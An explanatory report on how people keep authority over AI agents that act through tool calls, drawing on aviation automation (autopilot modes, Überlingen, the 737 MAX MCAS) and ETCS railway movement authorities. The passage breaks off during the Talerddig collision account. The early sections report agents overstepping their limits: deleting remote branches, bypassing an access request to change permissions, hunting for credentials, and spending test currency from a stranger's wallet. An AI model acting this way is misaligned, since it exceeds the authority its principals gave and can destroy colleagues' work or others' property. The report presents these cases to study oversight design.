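# Human authority over AI agents that act through software

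## AI agents, tool calls and the people who supervise them

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task by choosing and carrying out a series of actions through software tools. It can edit a file, send a message or delete a record itself, whereas a chatbot replies with text and leaves the reader to act on it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use the company's Claude models, notes that researchers have no agreed definition of an agent, and defines one as an AI system with tools that let it take actions. Programmers adopted agents first, and software engineering made up nearly half of the roughly one million agent actions in Anthropic's sample.

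People delegate work to an agent so they don't have to follow every step. The agent's principal, the person or organisation it acts for, still bears the consequences. The problem of human authority over agents is therefore how to keep final control over work that nobody follows in full. A principal can set limits in advance, approve selected actions, watch the rest, and stop or undo what goes wrong. The overseer, who does the approving, watching or stopping, may be the principal or someone else, such as a company's systems administrator.

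### The agent cycle

An agent is built around a language model, a program that produces text piece by piece. The model cannot open or change a file itself. It can only write a tool call, which is one command in a fixed format for another program to carry out. According to RLHF Book's *Basics of LLM Tool Use and The Road to Today’s Agents*, the model generates text until it emits a tool call, an external system executes the call and inserts the output into the same text, and the model continues from there. This cycle repeats until the model stops issuing calls or something outside the model stops the cycle.

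Before a proposed tool call runs, the surrounding software can check it against a rule, hold it until a person agrees, or refuse it. The files stay untouched in the meantime.

*How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic's account of the permission system in its programming agent, describes an incident from an internal log in which a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work within a repository, the shared store of a project's code. Programmers keep local branches on their own machines and remote branches on a server that the whole team uses. The agent listed the remote branches, constructed a pattern to match the old ones, and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the local branches.

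Each turn of the cycle worked as designed. The problem was that the request didn't specify which branches count as old, whether the agent could change anything on the server, or whose work it could delete. A branch that nobody has changed for three months may be useless, or it may hold a colleague's unfinished project. The agent decided all of this by itself, and the deletion was the first visible sign of what it had decided.

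Clearing abandoned branches is a realistic task to give an agent. *Cleaning 750 Stale Branches Across 5 Repos*, by TimeToBuildBob, describes an agent that cleared 750 of them in one session. It attributes the backlog partly to agents, which open two or three new branches a day.

### Permission, authority and autonomy

Permission is what the software lets the agent do. Authority is what the principal has entitled it to do, which may be much narrower. Autonomy is how much the agent does without a person's involvement. People often confuse the three, and a small office example helps to distinguish them.

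Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority*, written by the product leader Vivek Vuppala, describes a hypothetical employee, Emily, who asks her company's AI assistant to get her viewing access to one dashboard before a customer meeting. The quick way to do this is to let the assistant use a shared administrator account. The assistant then has permission to change what anyone can see, although its authority covers only one person's access to one dashboard. If Emily goes to lunch while it works, it also has high autonomy.

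The assistant's permission, authority and autonomy can each change independently. If it has a narrow account instead of the administrator's, its permission shrinks even though Emily's request is the same. If she adds a second dashboard to the request, she expands its authority without changing its permission. If she confirms each step, she reduces only its autonomy.

Vuppala's example is based on a real test. A tester told an assistant that the dashboard's owner was away and the deadline was tomorrow. The assistant skipped the required access request and tried to change the permissions directly, though nobody had attacked it or told it to do so. Security engineers call a trusted program a "confused deputy" when someone steers it into using its privileges for the wrong party. Part of the harm comes later, because the log records a valid change by an administrator's account but not who wanted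 it.

The reverse mismatch occurs when an agent has a legitimate task but lacks the access to finish it. Anthropic describes an agent that hit a login error partway through a job and began searching configuration files for other credentials. Finding a password would have expanded its permissions but not its authority. According to Tom's Guide's *An OpenAI agent questioned whether stealing crypto was ethical*, an OpenAI model went further in June 2026 and spent test currency from a stranger's wallet because the recovery phrase was public.

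An agent's authority can also change during a task. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) gives the example of a trading agent approved on certain assumptions about market volatility. A severe disruption can invalidate those assumptions without any change to the agent, its strategy or its credentials. Shajari argues that the agent should then trade within tighter limits, or only recommend trades, even though the exchange would still accept its orders.

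Anthropic instructs its automated checker to read requests strictly. Anything the agent chooses on its own counts as unauthorised until the user says otherwise, so "clean up my branches" does not cover a batch deletion. The checker will therefore sometimes block actions the user did intend. A strict reading still seems right for the branches, because a batch deletion may include a colleague's work, which the user cannot authorise the agent to delete without having that authority themselves.

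This report follows the more common usage, in which autonomy is a matter of degree. An agent can run all night unattended and remain under its principal's authority, provided the principal has set its limits and can withdraw them. Some writers use the word more narrowly. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) reserves it for an agent over which no principal retains authority, so it classes a self-driving car as "delegated" if the owner sets the destination and can override the trip.

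### Before, during and after

A person can oversee an agent before, during or after its actions. With approval before each action, the software holds every proposed call until the overseer agrees to it. With supervision while the agent runs, calls execute without waiting for approval, and the overseer watches, ready to interrupt. With review afterwards, the overseer reads the record of what the agent did. If the agent is deleting branches, the overseer might confirm each deletion, watch the deletions happen and stop the agent if necessary, or check a list of them the next morning.

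Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, group such methods by what they can achieve. They call a measure "control" if it operates before or during the action and aims to prevent failure. "Oversight" covers later review as well as policy and governance, and serves to detect, remedy or deter failures. The timing matters because an overseer who reads the list the next morning can only ask for the deleted branches to be restored. Approval also becomes review if the agent asks for it too late. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) observes that if an agent has already committed an irreversible action, its question to the user is notification rather than control.

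In practice, people tend to move from approving each action to watching the agent as they gain experience. Anthropic found that newer users of its programming agent approved all actions automatically in about 20% of sessions, and that this rose to over 40% among users with 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise rather than a loss of interest. The figures fit that interpretation, but experienced users may also bring harder tasks that go wrong more often. Anthropic has since announced, in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), that an automated check would replace step-by-step approval as the default on several plans because users were approving nearly every prompt.

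### Five levels of autonomy

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng et al., 2025) offers a finer scale, based on the user's role. It treats autonomy as the designer's decision, separate from how capable the agent is. To illustrate this, Feng and colleagues keep the model, the tools and the request (a research report on generative AI) constant and change only the user's role. The same exercise works for the branches.

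| Level | User's role | How the work divides | "Clean up old branches" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and decides; the agent helps on request | The user picks a branch and asks the agent who last changed it |
| 2 | Collaborator | Both plan and work, and the user can take over at any point | The agent sorts the local branches while the user goes through the remote ones |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and works, and asks for preferences and direction | The agent asks what counts as old and whether to include colleagues' branches |
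| 4 | Approver | The agent stops only for obstacles, missing credentials or sign-off on consequential actions | The agent presents 43 remote branches and asks for a yes or no |
| 5 | Observer | The agent makes every decision; the user can read logs and use an emergency off-switch | The user learns from the log which branches have gone |

A consultant tells the agent what "old" means, while an approver receives a finished answer and has to notice what is wrong with it. At Feng and colleagues' fifth level, the user can shut everything down but can't correct the agent's course. They think the risks of such agents may outweigh the benefits in most cases, with exceptions such as a sealed test environment.

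Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, adapt these levels, softening the fifth so that the observer can intervene, and add a scale for what the agent can reach and change. The scale starts with a model that has no tools and rises through safe local tools, read-only access to outside sources, and changes that are easy to roll back, to changes that are hard to undo. Feng and colleagues let a designer choose autonomy independently of reach. Safin and Balta accept that the two are separate choices but argue that some combinations are hard to justify, because a more autonomous agent gets fewer human corrections. Their argument is qualitative, illustrated with sketched curves rather than measurements, but the branch example supports it. An agent can list stale branches every night with nobody watching, but few teams would let it delete them from the server unsupervised.

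### Why nobody can check every call

Suppose an agent issues *n* tool calls in a run lasting *T* seconds, and a person needs *r* seconds to judge one call. Reviewing every call takes *n* × *r* seconds of a person's time, so keeping pace with the agent takes *n* × *r* / *T* people.

On the website for its openly available Kimi models, the Chinese company Moonshot AI describes a programming run in which the K2.6 model made over 4,000 tool calls in a little more than 12 hours, or about one every 11 seconds. If a reviewer spent 30 seconds on each call, checking them all would take more than 33 hours. Keeping up with one such agent would take nearly three people reading without a break, and keeping up with ten would take about 28. In a different run, K2.6 made over 1,000 calls in 13 hours, which one person could have checked in that time with more than eight hours of solid reading.

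The result depends heavily on *r*. At five seconds a call, a single reviewer could review all 4,000 in under six hours. But a reviewer who has only five seconds to read a delete command can't find out whether a colleague still needs the branch.

Much everyday use is on a far smaller scale than this. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which covers about 400,000 sessions, found that each prompt set off around ten actions on average and that a typical session had about four rounds of prompting. That is about 40 actions per session, which would take about 20 minutes to check. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study by Pan and colleagues of 86 deployed systems, 68% of which ran at most ten steps before a person intervened. A person could review every step such systems take, though the work would be tedious.

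Human supervision breaks down during long runs, and these are getting longer. OpenAI's *Run long horizon tasks with Codex* describes a coding agent that worked for about 25 hours without interruption and wrote about 30,000 lines of code. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* reports that in August 2026 a team of agents spent eleven days producing a computer-checked proof of the theorem, while people only occasionally commented on priorities or offered encouragement.

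People may not need to check every call, since many only read a file or run a search. If nine in ten of the 4,000 calls are harmless, reviewing the remaining 400 takes a little over three hours. But somebody has to decide before the run which kinds of call can go unreviewed, and that decision is itself a limit set in advance. Random checking avoids the decision but works badly, because if one call in the 4,000 does the damage, a reviewer who samples 400 has a one-in-ten chance of seeing it. Sorting calls by kind can also miss damage, since steps that look harmless separately can be harmful in combination. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) gives the example of reading a secret, writing it to a public file and then publishing the file.

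Manheim and Homewood argue that control requires either clearly defined limits or a person's immediate judgement about what to allow. On a long task, an agent makes too many calls for a person to judge more than a few as they happen, so human authority has to work mainly through limits. Engineers already govern fuel-injector pumps this way because the pumps act too fast for anyone to supervise, but a pump does one thing in conditions its designers know. Manheim and Homewood hold that limits suffice without a human only where someone has formalised all the relevant scenarios, and nobody has done that for an agent with broad access to a company's software. People therefore still need to be available to judge situations nobody foresaw when setting the limits. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) proposes much the same split, with routine work proceeding within declared limits and people reviewing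 where their judgement affects the outcome.

Authority over an agent is therefore limited both by how much the principal delegates to the agent and by how much time and attention the overseer has for it. The limits on delegation have to suit the overseer's capacity, since limits that generate 400 questions a day are no use to someone who can answer 40 properly. Judging each of the 750 branches for 30 seconds would take over six hours. A user who writes "only my own local branches, only those already merged into the main code, nothing on the server" makes most of those judgements in a minute, before the agent issues its first call.

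## How pilots delegate control to automation

Airline pilots have long kept authority over work that a machine does. By the 1930s they considered an autopilot essential for long-distance flying. By the 1990s an airliner could follow a programmed route for hours while the pilots did very little, but the captain was still responsible for the flight.

Charles Billings, a NASA researcher, wrote the guide *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation* (1991) after 35 years of working with pilots and air traffic controllers. He was responding to a complaint from the US airlines' trade association that nobody had a scientific basis for deciding which tasks to give the machine and which to give the pilot. Accident rates were level or falling at the time, but a new class of accident had appeared. In some of these accidents, the automation worked as designed but was in a mode that was unsafe in the circumstances.

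### From manual control to autonomous operation

Billings placed the ways of flying an aircraft on a continuum, ordered by how directly the pilot is involved.

| Mode | What the automation does | What the pilot does |
|---|---|---|
| Direct manual control | Background stabilising at most | Moves the controls |
| Assisted manual control | Amplifies the pilot's inputs, steadies the aircraft and displays guidance | Flies by hand with this help |
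| Shared control | Reshapes the pilot's inputs and keeps the aircraft within set limits | Steers through the computers |
| Management by delegation | Holds or changes heading, altitude and speed, or follows a navigation path | Chooses the targets |
| Management by consent | Pursues set goals but waits for agreement before each new phase or critical procedure | Agrees or refuses |
| Management by exception | Carries out the whole plan | Steps in to change it |
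| Autonomous operation | Follows its designers' instructions | Has no task to perform |

A crew can be at several points on Billings's scale at once, because the scale applies to each function separately. For instance, a pilot may set the engine thrust by hand while the autopilot steers. By contrast, each of Feng and colleagues' five levels for AI agents covers a whole task.

Pilots also move along the scale during a flight. When air traffic control changes a route late in a descent, reprogramming the flight management computer can take more attention than the crew can spare, so pilots often drop to a simpler mode and set the heading themselves. Billings warned that they can lose some of the automation's protection this way when they are busiest.

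### What a pilot hands over

An autopilot continuously adjusts the control surfaces, the hinged panels on the wings and tail that steer the aircraft, and the pilot does not have to approve each movement. Under management by delegation, the pilot sets a target for the autopilot, such as a heading of 270 degrees, an altitude of 30,000 feet or a path to the runway. At higher levels of delegation, the pilot hands over the whole route, and the flight management system works out the headings, altitudes and speeds.

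A heading or an altitude is a good thing to delegate because the pilot can state it exactly and check it on one instrument, and it leaves the automation little to decide. Delegating a whole route saves the pilot more work, but the automation makes more choices, and the crew has to know which mode it is in. The Airbus A320's "open descent" mode may have contributed to an Indian Airlines crash at Bangalore. The pilot flying seems to have recognised late that both pilots' guidance systems had to be in a different mode for the final approach. Airlines responded with procedures to keep crews from using open descent below a safe altitude. Billings questioned whether a procedure works as well as a design that is easier to understand.

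Researchers in air traffic control are now testing the delegation of whole flights to automation. *Human-Automation Flight Allocation in Shared Air Traffic Control* (de Rooij, 2025), from TU Delft, distinguishes two strategies for automating controllers' work. In a function-based strategy, the computer gradually takes over more of the work on every flight, while in a constraint-based strategy it takes over far more of the work, but only for some flights.

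Under the function-based strategy, a person and a computer share authority over the same flight. Experiments have linked this strategy to lost awareness, sudden peaks in workload and fading skills. Under the constraint-based strategy, either the controller or the computer has authority over each flight. The air traffic control centre at Maastricht is developing a system of this kind, in which the computer would take the routine flights and controllers would keep the complex ones.

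Choosing which flights to give the computer is difficult. In de Rooij's first simulator experiment, professional controllers from Maastricht could give it any flights they liked, and most largely ignored the suggestions they were shown. Most also rejected having the computer run one sector and the controller another, preferring to divide flights by how they interact with other traffic. In a later experiment, controllers rated the complexity of single flights. Their ratings differed, but they reliably identified the most and least complex flights. In the final and most realistic experiment, controllers again preferred to divide flights by interaction rather than by a simpler scheme based on traffic flows, though the gain in efficiency was small.

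These results suggest that delegated work should have few connections to the work the human keeps. If the computer's flight crosses the controller's, each has to allow for what the other will do. De Rooij concluded that, to reduce such conflicts, the computer should be able to issue the same instructions as the controllers and apply the same standing agreements about how traffic moves between sectors. A software team can avoid much of this trouble by giving an agent a self-contained project instead of files that a colleague is editing.

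### Consent and exception

Management by consent means the automation acts only after the human agrees. Billings's example was the A320, the first aircraft he knew of that would not start a programmed descent from cruising altitude until the pilot enabled it. The pilot has to understand what the system is about to do and judge whether it is right, in the time available. Billings liked the principle because it keeps pilots aware of what comes next and gives them a chance to object. But he insisted that the consent be informed, and thought researchers still had to find out how to keep it from becoming perfunctory.

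In *Management by Consent in Human-Machine Systems*, Olson and Sarter (2001) asked 30 pilots to fly eight simulated descents while responding to instructions from air traffic control. Each descent contained a different conflict, in which either the instruction had incompatible goals or the automation carried it out inappropriately. The pilots often missed the conflict and let the proposed action go ahead, especially under time pressure. They did worst when the automation carried out the instruction inappropriately, and they were most likely to miss this when it did more than they expected.

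A pilot who agrees to a descent may not realise that the system is about to do something else as well. Olson and Sarter blamed this on poor system feedback and pilots' difficulty in predicting what the system would do. Every scenario contained a conflict, so the results don't show how often consent fails on an ordinary flight. They do suggest that a confirmation prompt is weakest when the agent's plan goes beyond the request, as it did with the old branches.

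Under management by exception, the automation acts unless the human objects. A flight management system works this way once the crew has programmed it. To intervene, the pilot has to notice a problem, decide whether it is serious enough to step in, and take over. Billings worried that pilots with little to do for hours would get tired or distracted. Dekker and Woods (1999), in *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, identified a problem that even an alert supervisor would have.

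One study examined a proposed system in which aircraft would choose their own routes and air traffic controllers would step in only when necessary. Four controllers, a pilot and a flight dispatcher worked through an imagined incident in which an aircraft announced a climb and then lost its radio and its altitude reporting, so nobody knew where it would go. One controller proposed taking direct control of all incoming traffic, but others objected that this would be a scramble. Having every aircraft announce its moves would overload the controllers with messages, and controlling only the nearest few aircraft might steer them into the rest. The group agreed on none of these options, and one controller finally asked whether they had to do anything.

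Dekker and Woods call the decision of when to step in a double bind. A supervisor who steps in early has little evidence to justify it and may disrupt traffic that needed no intervention. By the time the evidence is clear, it may be too late to act. Experience may not help much, because a supervisor who steps in early never finds out whether it was necessary. An alarm doesn't solve the problem either, because someone has to set its threshold, and it will typically sound too early or too late.

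The study was small, and the participants worked from static radar pictures under rules they had only just learned, but unlike real controllers, they had no strict time limit. Dekker and Woods recommend that automation continuously report how much effort it needs to keep things on target, so that a supervisor can notice a problem developing. One of the accidents Billings describes supports this recommendation. Off San Francisco, the crew of a China Airlines 747 did not detect that an automated system was operating at its limits.

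An aircraft can use different methods of delegation for different tasks. Douglas, which built the MD-11 airliner, automated its response to most equipment faults, so pilots learned of a fault after the system had dealt with it. But Douglas avoided fully automating any task that would irreversibly affect the aircraft's ability to complete its mission. Billings asked whether some of the pilots' own actions should also require confirmation. In two cases, pilots had shut off the fuel to both engines shortly after take-off, thinking they were operating the electronic engine controls.

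### Limits that pilots can and cannot override

Billings derived his principles of human-centred automation from the pilot's legal position. US regulations make the pilot in command responsible for the safety of the flight and grant almost unlimited authority to ensure it. Billings reasoned that the pilot must be involved in the flight to command it, and must be informed to be involved. The pilot must also be able to monitor the automation for failures, which is possible only if it normally behaves predictably. Since people fail too, the automation should also monitor the pilot. Each part of the system should have information about what the others are trying to do.

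Automation must therefore not be able to take command away from the pilot. Billings described some engine controllers as potentially "insubordinate" because they cut an engine to idle if it ran too fast, whether or not the other engines were working. Pilots could not disable this feature.

Manufacturers disagreed about whether the automation should also limit the pilot. The A320's computers stop the pilot from exceeding set values for bank, pitch and angle of attack, which is the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. The pilot can exceed these limits only by switching off parts of the flight control computers or by flying below the values at which the protection cuts out. The MD-11 also has limits, but the pilot can override them by applying extra force to the controls. Boeing also chose overridable limits for the 777.

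An absolute limit still holds when the pilot is frightened, confused or wrong, but an overridable one lets the pilot respond to emergencies that the designers didn't foresee. Billings favoured overridable limits unless there were compelling reasons against them. He cited a wide-body aircraft that had to bank 50 degrees to avoid a collision. He also cited several flights on which pilots exceeded the legal load on the airframe and, in nearly every case, recovered the aircraft, though with damage. These cases are good evidence that exceeding a limit can save a flight. They don't show how many flights an absolute limit would save by stopping a pilot's mistake, and Billings conceded that such emergencies are too rare for data to settle the question easily.

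Billings also pointed out that an absolute limit gives ultimate command to the designer instead of the pilot. A principal faces a similar choice when deciding whether an overseer may lift an agent's limits during a task.

### Two instructions over Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian airliner and a DHL cargo jet were converging at the same altitude near Überlingen in southern Germany. Both carried TCAS, a collision avoidance system that detects nearby aircraft and tells one crew to climb and the other to descend. A Swiss air traffic controller noticed the danger late and told the Russian crew to descend. Seconds later, TCAS told the same crew to climb and the cargo crew to descend. The Russian crew followed the controller and the cargo crew followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended and collided, killing all 71 people on board.

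If both crews had followed TCAS, one aircraft would have climbed while the other descended. The controller's instruction would probably have worked too if the cargo jet had stayed level. The aircraft collided because each crew obeyed a different source, and the rules at the time were not clear enough about which one took precedence.

Billings had quoted, with approval, the principle that pilots are responsible for the safe operation of their aircraft and controllers for keeping aircraft apart. The gap in this division was easy to overlook because it appears only when a device in the cockpit also gives instructions for keeping aircraft apart. The system also failed to meet Billings's principle that each part should know what the others are trying to do. The controller did not know that TCAS had instructed the Russian crew to climb, and repeated the instruction to descend.

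A social scientist writing for CASTAC (2013), an anthropologists' group, observed that scholars mostly discuss legitimate authority in relation to states and religions, whereas these conflicts begin and end within minutes or seconds. People may also reason worse during such a conflict. *Authority Management and Conflict Solving in Human-Machine Systems* (Tessier and Dehais, 2012) describes an experiment in which a conflict with an automated system led the operator to persist with one course of action and focus too narrowly. The rule for which instruction takes precedence therefore has to be set before a conflict starts. After Überlingen, international rules explicitly required pilots to follow TCAS even if a controller told them otherwise. An AI agent that takes instructions from both a user and a company administrator needs a similar rule.

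### How limited commands added up on the 737 MAX

Lion Air Flight 610 crashed in October 2018, killing all 189 people on board, and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed in March 2019, killing all 157. Both planes were Boeing 737 MAX airliners, and both crashes involved flight control software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS).

The Boeing 737 MAX has larger engines than its predecessor, mounted higher and further forward. Near a stall and in some tight manoeuvres, they made the control column feel lighter than US rules allow, so Boeing added MCAS. When the angle of attack passed a threshold in manual flight, MCAS pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. The pilot then had to pull harder on the column, as the rules required.

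Boeing had limited each of these commands to 2.5 degrees of stabiliser movement, according to the US aviation regulator's *Summary of the FAA's Review of the Boeing 737 MAX* (FAA, 2020). At 0.27 degrees a second, this took about nine seconds. The limit was lower at high speed, where the stabiliser has more effect. Pilots could override MCAS with the electric trim switches on the control wheel, or disable it with cutout switches between the seats.

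However, MCAS relied on a single angle-of-attack sensor. If that sensor wrongly reported a high angle, the following sequence could repeat:

1. MCAS moved the stabiliser to push the nose down.
2. A pilot pressed the trim switch to bring the nose back up.
3. The pilot released the switch, which reset MCAS.
4. Five seconds later, with the sensor still reporting a high angle, MCAS issued another command.

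Each new MCAS command moved the stabiliser by a set amount from its current position. Suppose each command moves it 2.5 degrees nose-down and a busy pilot trims back only 1.5. After four rounds, which can take little more than a minute, the stabiliser has moved four degrees nose-down, although no command exceeded its limit. According to the FAA, repeated commands put the stabiliser so far out of position that the crews could not counter it with the control column alone.

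Even if each automated action is limited, repeated actions can add up to a large effect unless the designer also limits their number or their total effect. The original MCAS had neither of these additional limits. The pilots' override made this worse, because releasing the trim switch allowed MCAS to act again.

Regulators grounded the aircraft after the second crash, and Boeing redesigned the software. The FAA describes these corrections:

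| Problem | Original design | Revised design |
|---|---|---|
| False readings | MCAS relied on one sensor | MCAS compares two sensors and shuts down for the rest of the flight if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees for a set time |
| Repetition | MCAS could act again after each use of the trim switch | MCAS acts once per high-angle event and resets only when the angle has fallen well below the threshold |
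| Total movement | Each command added to the last, whatever the stabiliser's position | MCAS shuts down for the rest of the flight if the stabiliser has moved too far from where it stood at the first activation |
| Computer faults | A faulty flight computer could move the stabiliser until the pilots stepped in | Two flight computers check each other's stabiliser commands, and either can block the other |
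| Reliance on pilots | Safety could depend on a prompt response | Safety after a foreseeable stabiliser failure does not depend on how fast the crew acts |

Under the new design, a pilot's override no longer resets the amount of trim MCAS can apply. If the pilot trims during an MCAS command, MCAS pauses, and afterwards it can apply only what remains of the original amount. When the angle of attack falls again, MCAS reverses its own input.

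The limit on total movement restricts how far MCAS can move the stabiliser from its position at first activation, however many commands it issues. The software resets this reference position after one minute on autopilot or five minutes of manual flight below the threshold. Boeing chose the limit so that pilots can always keep the aircraft level with the column alone. A railway's movement authority is similar, since it sets a point that the train may not pass. With the other changes in place, the FAA does not expect MCAS ever to reach its limit.

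The FAA's *Technical Advisory Board on the Design Change to the B737 MAX* (2020), a review by experts who had no part in the original certification, traces the check between computers to a different danger, a possible processor and memory failure found in simulator tests. The checking computer uses the same data as the computer it checks, so it can catch a wrong calculation but not a wrong sensor reading. That is why the software also has to compare the two sensors. The board found the revised design safe enough for the aircraft to return to service.

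Boeing and the FAA originally relied on pilots to handle an MCAS failure. On the flight before the Lion Air crash, the aircraft's crew encountered the same fault, used the cutout switches and landed at their destination. The FAA concluded that an average crew with no prior warning could do the same. After the crash, it ordered crews to follow a revised procedure as an interim measure. That order was in force when the Ethiopian Airlines aircraft crashed four months later.

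One crew's success was weak evidence of how an average crew would respond. Robert Sumwalt, chairman of the NTSB, the US accident investigator, said that the crews in the two accidents had faced multiple alarms at the same time and had not reacted as Boeing and the FAA had assumed. The Flight Safety Foundation reported the NTSB's concern that the hazard assessments for the flight controls relied on those assumptions about pilots' reactions.

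A person can serve as a backstop for automation only if they have time to act. A flight crew has to notice the fault among the other alarms, identify it and carry out the remedy, all while the fault continues. The FAA now requires that safe flight after any foreseeable failure of the stabiliser system not depend on how quickly the crew completes a procedure. Pilots still have the cutout switches, with better instructions and training for using them, but the aircraft has to stay controllable while they work out what has gone wrong.

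## How railways limit a train's authority to move

A railway limits how far a train may travel, not each movement of the driver's controls. A train can't steer around an obstacle, and steel wheels grip steel rails so weakly that a fast train can take over a kilometre to stop. By the time a driver sees another train on the line, it is often too late to stop before reaching it. Railways therefore set in advance a point that each train may not pass. They have marked this point with signals, stop boards, hand signals and written orders. EU rules treat passing it without permission as the same kind of incident whichever of these is used, according to the European Union Agency for Railways' *End of authority passed without permission*.

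The European Train Control System (ETCS), which European railways developed to replace incompatible national systems, sets the point electronically with a movement authority. ERA's *Glossary of Terms and Abbreviations* (2023) defines a movement authority as permission for a train to run to a specific location, within what the infrastructure allows.

### What a movement authority contains

The Cambrian lines in Wales have used ETCS since 2011. They are mostly single track, with loops where trains going in opposite directions can pass. *Collision between two passenger trains near Talerddig, Powys* (2026), a report by Britain's rail accident investigators (RAIB), describes a signaller's plan for two trains to pass at the Talerddig loop on the evening of 21 October 2024. The westbound train would enter the loop and stop at a lineside marker, where its authority ended. After the eastbound train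 had passed on the other track, the westbound train would receive authority to continue along the single line.

The signaller chooses the routes, but most of the process is automated. The interlocking prevents the signaller from setting routes that conflict, and locks the points, the movable rails that direct a train from one track to another. A computer called the radio block centre receives each train's position by radio and sends back its movement authority. On simpler ETCS lines, track-mounted transponders called balises pass the authority to the train as it runs over them.

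The authority and the data that come with it cover four things:

- **The end of authority** is the place where the train's speed must be zero.
- **The danger point** lies beyond the end of authority. It is the furthest place the front of the train can reach without creating a hazard. The railway may also keep a stretch of track beyond a signal empty, called an overlap, in case the brakes work less well than expected.
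- **The track description** gives the speed limits and gradients along the way. If it does not reach as far as the authority does, the train's computer must reject the authority.
- **Timers** can apply to individual sections of the authority.

### How an authority grows and lapses

When the train ahead clears a section of track, the radio block centre sends the train behind a new authority that includes that section. If each extension arrives before the driver has to start braking for the previous end point, the train can run at full speed for hours on a series of short authorities. Most railways divide the line into fixed sections. With a "moving block", the section's length depends on the position of the train ahead, so the authority can grow continuously as that train moves away.

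On a line that relies on balises alone, a train that has slowed for a stop signal can't receive notice that the signal has cleared until it reaches the next balise. ETCS therefore permits a low "release speed" for the last stretch, so that the train can creep up to the balise. If the train's computer calculates this speed, the speed must be low enough for the train to stop before the danger point.

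An authority can also shrink without any new message. When a section's timer runs out, the computer on the train removes that section and moves the end of authority closer. ERA's *ERTMS/ETCS Functional Requirements Specification* (2007) lets each country decide what happens when a train loses radio contact. The train may apply its emergency brake or its full service brake (the ordinary brake at its strongest). It may also carry on to the end of the authority it already holds, which is tolerable only because that authority has an end.

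### How the train's computer enforces the limit

ERA's *Introduction to ETCS Braking Curves* (2020) explains how the computer on the train supervises the approach to a stopping point:

1. The computer starts from the stopping point and works backwards, using the gradients and the train's braking power, to predict how the train's speed would fall under emergency braking. This prediction of speed against distance is a braking curve.
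2. Several times a second, it calculates how much distance the train would need if the emergency brake came on now. It assumes that the train may be going faster than measured, and that any acceleration will continue until the brakes take hold.
3. As the train nears the point where it must slow, the screen in the cab invites the driver to brake. In ERA's passenger examples, the driver has nine seconds to respond before the train would exceed the permitted speed.
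4. If the train does exceed the permitted speed, the driver gets a more prominent display and an audible warning. The driver has four seconds between the permitted-speed limit and the emergency brake.
5. On trains with this feature, the computer then applies the full service brake. This avoids frequent emergency braking, which can damage both train and track.
6. If the train still reaches the last safe point for emergency braking, the computer applies the emergency brake.

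Until the train comes close to one of these limits, the driver can accelerate, coast or brake without the computer's approval. This is management by exception with the roles reversed, since a machine supervises a person.

The computer applies the brakes directly, without the driver. The driver can't release the emergency brake until the train has stopped, unless national rules allow it once the speed is low enough. A train that passes its end of authority "trips", which means the emergency brake stays on until the train has stopped and the driver has acknowledged the trip.

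Drivers sometimes have to pass a stop signal, for instance when it has failed. To do this, a driver must obtain permission, slow to a set speed and select an override, which the train records. ETCS differs from both the A320 and the MD-11 because the driver can go past the limit, but only with someone else's agreement. Staff can also disconnect the equipment from the brakes, and the train records that too.

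The computer may still depend on the driver for one input, the train's braking power. A train with a fixed set of coaches can carry its braking data in memory, but for trains whose make-up varies, the driver or another member of staff types in the figure. If the figure is too high, the computer will underestimate the distance the train needs to stop.

### How much distance a train needs

A train covers some distance before its brakes take hold and more while it slows. If *v* is its speed, *t* the delay and *a* the rate of braking, the total is:

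*d* = *v* × *t* + *v*² / (2 × *a*)

Suppose, for illustration, that the delay is 3 seconds and the train brakes at 0.7 metres per second squared. At 160 km/h (44.4 metres per second), the train travels 133 metres during the delay and 1,411 metres while braking, a total of about 1,540 metres. At 80 km/h, it travels 67 metres during the delay and 353 metres while braking, a total of about 420 metres. Halving the speed cuts the total to just over a quarter because braking distance is proportional to the square of the speed.

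ERA's examples are more detailed. Each assumes a downhill slope of 1 in 100 and gives a total measured from the first invitation to brake.

| Train | Speed | Total distance | Allowed for the driver to react | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passenger train, three coaches | 160 km/h | 2,107 m | 578 m | 1,529 m |
| High-speed passenger train | 300 km/h | 7,513 m | 1,083 m | 6,430 m |
| Freight train, faster-acting brakes | 160 km/h | 2,961 m | 858 m | 2,103 m |
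| Freight train, slower-acting brakes | 100 km/h | 2,189 m | 658 m | 1,531 m |

The remainder for the three-coach train is within 15 metres of the illustrative result, partly because the braking assumptions are similar. ERA allows 3.5 seconds for that train's emergency brake to build up, during which the train travels 156 metres. Stopping in the other 1,373 metres requires an average deceleration of about 0.72 metres per second squared.

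The train's nominal braking rate is much higher than that, at roughly 1.2 to 1.3. ERA reduces the figure to allow for wet rails, slope, errors in measuring speed and variation between brakes. On dry rails, it asks for a braking rate that the train will fail to reach only once in 100 million emergency stops. The margin is therefore based on the least braking the train can be relied on to achieve, so most trains would stop well short.

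The computer must also start slowing a train earlier when it has less exact data about the brakes. When ERA repeated the calculation for the same three-coach train on the same track, using the typed-in figure for braking power, the total distance rose by 357 metres, from 2,107 to 2,464.

With lineside signals, every driver starts braking at the same warning signal, so trains with weaker brakes have to run more slowly. Under ETCS, these trains can run at the line speed and start braking sooner. The last row of the table shows that a freight train, with its weaker brakes, needs as much room to stop from 100 km/h as a passenger train needs from 160 km/h.

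### The collision at Talerddig

That evening, the westbound train did not stop at its marker. ETCS applied the full service brake about 640 metres before the marker, when the train was travelling at 91 km/h, and the driver probably did the same at about the same moment. Some six seconds later, ETCS applied the emergency brake, when the train was 500 metres from the marker and had slowed to 80 km/h.

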